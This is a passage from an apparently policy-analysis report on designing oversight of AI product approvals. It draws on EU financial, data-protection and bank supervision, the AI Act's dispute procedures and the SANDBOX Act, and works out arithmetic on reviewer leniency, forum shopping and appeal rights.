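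The proposal to move supervision to ESMA is part of a wider package on EU financial markets. It is not yet law, and the member states' finance ministers and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text. In October 2026 the ministers agreed that only the most significant cross-border crypto firms should move to ESMA at once, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, puts the number at ten to fifteen firms and complains that national authorities could still pause most of ESMA's decisions. Austria's finance minister backed the compromise although it did not meet all the country's concerns, according to APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026). On 7 December a committee of the Parliament adopted a position that would give ESMA wider powers over clearing houses and securities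 depositories than the ministers want, according to Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma*.

Under the ministers' version, most crypto firms would keep a national supervisor, so ESMA would still need some way to check that the national authorities agree.

### What comparison can miss

Checking reviewers is much easier than replacing them. Duplicating a tenth of the papers added about 10% to NeurIPS's workload, and no committee lost its authority. But checks on past decisions come too late for people a bad approval has harmed. ESMA's reviewers, for example, read the Maltese file after the firm had its licence.

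Peers may also hold back, because the officials they criticise may review them next. In the Maltese case, the reviewers criticised a fellow authority, but mildly, and the public never learned which firm was involved. The French regulator was blunter, but France also competes with Malta for crypto firms. An organiser who relies on peers therefore has to allow for rivalry as well as politeness.

Pressure to agree can make reviewers worse. If the organiser rewards agreement, a reviewer who suspects an unusual fault may keep quiet because the others will probably approve. Reviewers could also settle on the most lenient standard among them, which would end forum shopping without protecting any patients. If the organiser publishes a ranking before correcting the lenient reviewers, developers will know which ones to choose.

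### A version for AI reviewers

Suppose five reviewers together decide 1,000 applications a year for products like the medical agent. A workable scheme might run as follows:

1. Over the year, the organiser sends every reviewer the same 30 test systems, 20 with planted faults and 10 sound ones. Real developers lend their names, because a company with no history would give the test away.
2. It also sends 50 real applications, chosen at random, to a second reviewer. The developer waits for both decisions, so in these cases the check comes before approval.
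3. If a reviewer approves four or more of the 20 faulty systems, another team re-examines 30 of its recent approvals, also chosen at random.
4. Until that team has finished, other places need not accept the reviewer's new approvals unless a second reviewer agrees.

This adds 200 reviews a year, or 20%, plus the work of building the test systems.

The threshold of four comes from the earlier example, in which a strict reviewer passes 5% of unsafe systems and a lenient one passes 40%. Out of 20 faulty systems, the strict reviewer would pass one on average and the lenient one eight. A threshold of four would catch the lenient reviewer 98% of the time and wrongly flag a strict one less than 2% of the time. But with four strict reviewers, the chance of flagging at least one of them is about 6% each year, so the alarm should lead to a closer look rather than a penalty.

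Real applications are far less efficient than planted faults for detecting a difference in leniency. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are unsafe and that both reviewers approve 80% of safe systems. In 100 shared cases, the lenient reviewer would approve about 20 that the strict one rejected, and the strict one would approve about 13 that the lenient one rejected. Most of these would be chance disagreements about safe systems. The organiser would need more than 500 shared cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the scheme relies on planted faults. The 50 shared applications are meant to reveal faults that nobody thought to plant, and someone should read the reasons behind every disagreement.

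The re-examination would then show how much damage the leniency had done. About one in nine of the lenient reviewer's approvals would be unsafe, so a sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one unsafe approval. The organiser could also order a re-examination after a serious accident, or when a reviewer's share of applications suddenly jumps, as Waco's share of patent suits did. A jump alone would not prove leniency.

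The 20 faults have to differ, or the scheme will test for the same thing 20 times. The organiser also has to replace them each year, because reviewers will learn what to look for. Even then, the tests can contain only faults that someone has thought of.

The most advanced models provide too few cases for any of these statistics. The six companies in the White House accord may each need only a handful of audits a year. Building 20 faulty versions of a leading model would require the developer's help and create 20 more models to keep secure. An independent team could instead read one complete audit file from each auditor and repeat some of its tests before release. This would resemble the Malta review but happen early enough to stop an approval.

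## Sending disputed cases to a central body

A consistency review can show that two reviewers disagree about the medical agent, but someone still has to decide whether patients get it. Central escalation means passing a disputed or high-stakes case to one higher body whose decision binds the others. Ordinary cases stay where they are, so a company's safety and health teams could still approve most products themselves and send only their disagreements to a higher committee. Full centralisation, by contrast, gives one body all the cases from the start, as the EU did when it made the AI Office the sole authority over some AI systems.

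### Design choices

The designer of such a scheme has to choose what sends a case to the central body. The trigger can be a disagreement between reviewers, a refusal, a complaint or a feature of the product, such as the ability to change doses without a doctor. Disagreement works as a trigger only if two reviewers look at the same case, so it misses a developer who goes straight to the most lenient reviewer.

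Someone must also have the right to send the case to the central body. This could be the refused developer, another reviewer, a reviewer who is unsure, or an outsider such as a patients' group.

The scheme also needs a rule for what happens while the central body deliberates. Suppose the health team has approved the medical agent and the safety team objects. If nothing changes until the central body decides, the effect on patients depends on whether the agent is already on sale. Before launch, the delay protects patients from a dangerous agent but denies them a good one. After launch, patients keep using the agent and remain exposed to any danger it poses.

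The central body's answer can bind the reviewers or only advise them. Advice is easy to ignore, as the judges of northern Texas did when the Judicial Conference recommended assigning cases at random.

### Who may send a case up

The right to send a case to the central body affects the results most. The reviewers described earlier each pass 10% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones, and they err independently. Suppose two of them review every system and a third, equally accurate reviewer settles their disagreements. An unsafe system passes if both approve it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), or if they split and the third approves it (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8%). This arrangement passes 2.8% of unsafe systems and 89.6% of safe ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts.

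Suppose one reviewer looks at each system, and a refused developer can appeal to a central body of the same quality. The chance of approval rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% for an unsafe system and to 96% for a safe one. A developer who could try two reviewers of equal rank would have the same odds, because the appeal is also a second chance at approval.

The table adds three other arrangements. The last column assumes that 200 of 1,000 applicants are unsafe and that everyone who can send a case to the central body does so.

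| Arrangement | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Cases the central body hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no escalation | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| Two reviewers; central body settles disagreements | 2.8% | 89.6% | 292 |
| Two reviewers must agree to approve; any refused developer can appeal | 10.9% | 92.8% | 486 |
| One reviewer; refused developers can appeal | 19% | 96% | 340 |
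| One reviewer; objectors can challenge approvals | 1% | 64% | 660 |
| One reviewer; both sides can appeal | 10% | 80% | 1,000 |

Part of the advantage of sending disagreements to a central body comes from paying for a second review of every system. But allowing any refused developer to appeal after two reviews costs the same up to that point, and it lets through nearly four times as many unsafe systems. For 81% of unsafe systems, both reviewers refuse approval. Those refusals are final if only disagreements go to the central body, whereas a general right of appeal gives each of those developers a third try.

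If both sides always appeal, the central body decides every case and the first review makes no difference. In practice, refused developers would probably appeal far more often than patients, who may not know that a review took place.

A developer could fairly reply that an appeals body should be better than the reviewers below it. Suppose it has more time and better tests, and approves 95% of safe systems and only 1% of unsafe ones. Letting refused developers appeal would then raise the share of safe systems approved from 80% to 99%, and the share of unsafe systems approved from 10% to 10.9%. That trade looks good, but the share of unsafe systems approved can't fall below 10%, however good the central body is, because nobody appeals the first reviewer's wrongful approvals.

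This gap matters most when developers shop for lenient reviewers. Suppose a developer picks the lenient reviewer from the earlier example, who passes 40% of unsafe systems, and the central body is as strict as the other reviewers, who pass 5%. If only refused developers can appeal, 43% of unsafe systems get through. If a strict reviewer also looks at each system and the central body settles disagreements, 4% get through. A strict central body therefore does little against forum shopping unless someone other than the developer can bring it a case.

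### The European Data Protection Board

Under European data protection law, a regulator that disagrees with another's decision can get the case sent to a central body. The lead authority in a cross-border case must send its draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, and they can object. If the lead authority won't accept an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the authorities decide by a two-thirds majority or, if that fails, by a simple majority (Privacy World, *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts*, 2026). The lead authority must follow the Board's decision. The company under investigation can't start this process.

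In the best-known case, the Irish authority circulated a draft decision in December 2020 that found WhatsApp had not told people clearly enough how it used their data. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records that eight other authorities objected and that Ireland referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021. On 28 July the Board told Ireland to raise the fine, and in September Ireland set it at €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had first proposed.

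The Board rarely issues such decisions. By November 2023, lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions and the Board had settled nine disputes, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). In all nine, the Board told the lead authority to change its draft. Eight of the nine drafts were Irish, which is unsurprising because many technology companies have their European base in Ireland. The Board issued a tenth decision, against Belgium, in May 2026.

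The lead authorities lost all ten cases, but this does not prove that they were wrong, since the judges were their peers and the objectors could vote. The Board also did not always side with the stricter authority. The EDPB's register of decisions, *Verbindliche Beschlüsse*, includes a 2021 case under a separate urgent procedure, in which Hamburg wanted final measures against Facebook. The Board declined to order them and told Ireland to investigate instead.

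A lenient reviewer can avoid finding a violation by not looking for one, and a central body cannot correct that by changing the verdict on an incomplete investigation. Ireland argued in court that the Board could not order more investigation. The Brussels Times' *Personal data* reports that the EU court rejected Ireland's challenges to three decisions. The Board can therefore order a lead authority to investigate what it left out. A central body for AI would need the same power, or a reviewer could protect the medical agent by never testing its doses.

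#### Five years for a cookie banner

The Belgian dispute shows how slow this can be. In August 2021, according to the decision (EDPB (2026)), someone represented by the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority about the website of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. The complaint concerned the site's cookie banner, the notice that asks visitors to accept tracking. Austria passed it to Belgium in 2023. In 2025 Belgium proposed to dismiss it, arguing that noyb had really been behind the complaint, and Austria objected. The Board told Belgium to examine the merits, as EDPB (2026) announced. Belgium formally agreed on 9 July 2026, nearly five years after the complaint, when nobody had yet decided whether the banner was legal.

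The Board was responsible for only a small part of that delay, and it resolved a conflict that the two authorities could not have settled between themselves, because each felt bound by its own country's courts. A Brussels court had found similar complaints by noyb abusive, while Austrian courts had rejected that argument.

Belgium's data protection authority says it dismissed 16 other cookie-banner complaints in 2025, partly on the same reasoning (Belgian DPA, 2026). It sent drafts to Austria in only three cases, and in two of those the complainant later withdrew, so the Board overruled Belgium once. If the Board's reasoning also applied to the 16 dismissals, they stood because nobody had appealed and no other authority had objected.

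Using the right to object also takes staff. By the time of the Commission's 2024 review, authorities had reported raising 289 objections. German authorities had raised 101 of them, while authorities in 12 of the 30 countries under the law had raised none. Smaller authorities told researchers that they couldn't participate fully in the Board's work. The Commission warned that each dispute takes considerable resources and delays the outcome for complainants.

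The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although Mondaq reports that authorities completed 572 cross-border cases in 2025. The EU institutions' own privacy supervisor, EDPS (2026), sees this as progress in building consensus. Lead authorities may have started writing stricter drafts because they expected to lose disputes, which would mean that the Board works partly through the threat of a ruling. But the count of decisions would look the same if potential objectors had decided that a dispute was not worth the trouble.

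In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation meant to speed up cases. It applies from April 2027 and adds common steps and deadlines, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate, or 27 in the most complex cases. One of the Commission's aims in proposing the law was to get authorities to agree earlier so that fewer disputes reached the Board. That would save time, but an early compromise between a strict authority and a lenient one may land halfway between their positions.

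#### Asking before approving

The Board also has a procedure that does not require a dispute. Before a national authority approves certain arrangements, such as a multinational's rules for moving personal data among its subsidiaries, it must ask the Board for an opinion. The opinion is advisory, but if the authority does not follow it or never asked for it, the case can go to the Board for a binding decision, according to the Board's guidelines on disputes (EDPB (2025)). By the end of 2025, the Board had issued 217 such opinions.

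This procedure suits AI approvals better than the one that raised WhatsApp's fine because it applies to approvals rather than penalties, happens before the approval takes effect, and doesn't depend on a busy authority in another country noticing a problem. If California's auditors could give the medical agent a certificate that Nevada had to accept, the rules could likewise require a joint board of the states to see the case first.

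### Moving the biggest banks to one supervisor

Europe has also tried full centralisation in bank supervision. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the euro area's roughly 120 most significant banks, most of which had assets above €30 billion. National supervisors continued to supervise smaller banks, so economists could compare the two groups.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared banks that had lent to the same company. Banks must hold capital, a cushion against losses, in proportion to the risk of each loan. When two banks lend to the same company, the company's own risk can't explain why one has to hold more capital. The paper found that banks under the European Central Bank (ECB) had to increase their capital for such loans compared with banks under national supervisors. The ECB also ended the preferential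 treatment that national supervisors had been giving larger banks.

This is good evidence that a distant supervisor can be stricter and more even-handed, and it agrees with the finding that American federal examiners graded banks more harshly than state examiners did. It also weighs against the fear that one central body is easier to capture, since the favouritism in the euro area was local.

The change had costs too. The banks' own risk models became less informative under the ECB, which suggests that local supervisors had known things that a uniform approach missed. Some especially risky lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not directly supervise, much as patent suits left Waco for other courtrooms. Companies that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment. It is hard to judge from those figures whether this was a loss or the end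 of some unwise lending.

The ECB examined the big banks' books before it took over their supervision. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017) found in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe* that those banks had already cut lending relative to other banks in anticipation. Some of the early effects may therefore have come from that one inspection and not from centralisation.

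A central body that relies on local staff for information may also get less of it. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2021), Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez modelled a central supervisor that makes all the decisions while local supervisors collect the facts. If the two want different things, the local supervisors have less reason to investigate, since the central supervisor may use what they find to make a decision they dislike. Banks could then take more risk even though the central supervisor is tougher. Similarly, a state official who wanted the medical agent for the state's patients, but expected a national AI board to refuse it, might not look very hard for wrong doses.

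### Disputes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an escalation procedure, but only a restriction can start it. Suppose Spain's authority finds that a hiring tool breaks the Act by discriminating against women, and that the problem is not confined to Spain. The European Commission's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81* set out what follows:

1. Spain orders the developer to fix or withdraw the tool within 15 working days at most.
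2. If the developer doesn't, Spain provisionally restricts or bans the tool in its own market and notifies the Commission and the other countries.
3. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats Spain's measure as justified, and the other authorities must act against the tool as well.
4. If an authority objects, the Commission consults Spain and the developer and decides within six months of Spain's notification. Either every country must restrict the tool, or Spain must lift its measure.

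For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

One country's ban spreads across the EU unless someone objects, so the default favours the strict authority. This is the reverse of a system in which one country's approval spreads. The procedure also covers products that a lenient notified body has certified, so choosing a lenient certifier would not permanently protect a developer from a ban. The developer has no right to start the process, but it could ask a friendly authority to object, and the authority of a country where it employs people might be willing.

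Spain has no equivalent procedure for challenging another country's inaction, but it hardly needs one because it can act in its own market even if the Irish authority disagrees. The weakness is the wait for the Commission's decision, during which people outside Spain may still be applying for jobs through the tool. Nobody knows how well this works, because the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring do not apply yet.

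Spain can't use this route against systems that only the AI Office supervises. It can only send the AI Office a request, which the office must answer within four months. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and go through the country's single contact point, which many countries were slow to name. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can decline it.

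A duty to answer is much weaker than the data protection authorities' power to outvote one of their own. If the AI Office declines, the regulation gives Spain no other body to turn to, although a government could try the EU courts. A developer that the AI Office fines can go to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The regulation requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations and on companies' binding commitments, but not its refusals to act, so the public might never learn that it had turned down ten countries' requests about the same assistant.

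### The case against a central body

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended the overlap between agencies that central bodies are meant to remove. The article opens with the emergency landing of a plane with a faulty rudder, which the pilot could compensate for with other controls. Landau thought reformers who called every overlap wasteful were giving up this kind of protection. If one part fails once in 100 times and an independent backup fails equally often, both fail together only once in 10,000. A government can therefore be more reliable than any of its agencies, but an agency without a backup has to be reliable on its own.

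Landau's argument is strong, but it depends on the backup being able to do the job of the part that failed. A second reviewer who can only approve what the first refused makes approval more likely and can't stop anything the first wrongly approved.

The argument is also right that centralisation carries a real danger. Suppose each of 27 national reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they err independently, about three will miss it, and the countries that catch it can warn the rest. A single European reviewer with the same skill has a 10% chance of missing the flaw everywhere. Without warnings, the average share of countries exposed is the same in both systems. But when the single reviewer misses the flaw, no country has refused the product, so people have less reason to suspect a mistake.

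A central body could also be overloaded. In the arithmetic above, if it heard every refused developer's appeal, it would get 340 cases for every 1,000 applications, and more than half of those systems would be unsafe. The EDPB, which settles about one dispute a year, had a budget for 47 staff in 2025. A central AI reviewer with that many staff and hundreds of appeals would probably end up approving any system whose paperwork looked fine.

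A central body might also lack expertise. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warn that a new national AI agency could attract specialists but know too little about particular industries. Banking supervisors, for example, have tested machine-learning models for years. Novelli and colleagues prefer a team of AI experts inside an existing regulator and, at EU level, a mixture of Commission departments and separate agencies.

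#### When the central body is the lenient one

A central body may be more lenient than the reviewers it overrules. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most state laws against predatory mortgages. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) linked the exemption to more defaults on some types of mortgage in states with strict laws.

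The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for waivers from federal rules that stood in the way of their products. The agency responsible for the rule would consider the request, but if it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which could grant the waiver anyway. Each waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for up to ten years in all.

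Cruz has a reasonable case for it. Agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined products like the medical agent, and officials get more blame for an accident than for a useful product that never arrives. An office that sees requests to every agency might notice if one agency refuses them all. Applicants would also have to describe their product's risks and how they would control them.

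But only the company could appeal, and the White House office hearing the appeal also works to promote American technology. A patients' group that thought the agency had granted a waiver too easily would have no equivalent appeal. Suppose the agency passes 5% of unsafe systems and the White House office 40%. Then 43% of unsafe systems would get through, the same share as if the developer had gone to the lenient reviewer first and the strict one second. The developer would not have to work out which reviewer was lenient, because the law would already direct its appeals to that office.

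### Limiting the damage

Some of these objections apply only to certain designs. An appeals body that hears only cases in which reviewers have split can't approve a system that all of them refused, so even a fairly lenient one does limited harm. With two reviewers who each pass 5% of unsafe systems, a central body that passed 40% would raise the share of unsafe systems approved from 0.25% to about 4%. If developers could appeal any refusal, the share would be about 40%.

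The extra work of double review is also manageable if it covers only products that could do serious harm. If one application in five went to two reviewers, and a central body settled their disagreements, the scheme would need about 26% more reviews than assigning one reviewer to every application. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which products needed two reviewers, or developers would describe their products in ways that avoided the second review.

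Landau's worry about a single point of failure is harder to address, because a central body whose decisions bind everyone is meant to have the final say. One possible compromise, based on the AI Act's provisional bans and the data protection authorities' urgent procedure, is to let a local reviewer block a product in its own jurisdiction for a few months while the central body reconsiders. One stubborn official could then delay a safe product, but only in that jurisdiction and for a limited time.

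The central body also needs a deadline and a rule for which side prevails if it misses it. The FDA's rule on combination products assigns a product to the manufacturer's preferred centre if the agency doesn't answer within 60 days. A safer default for the medical agent would let it launch only in the state whose own reviewer had approved it, until the central body answered.
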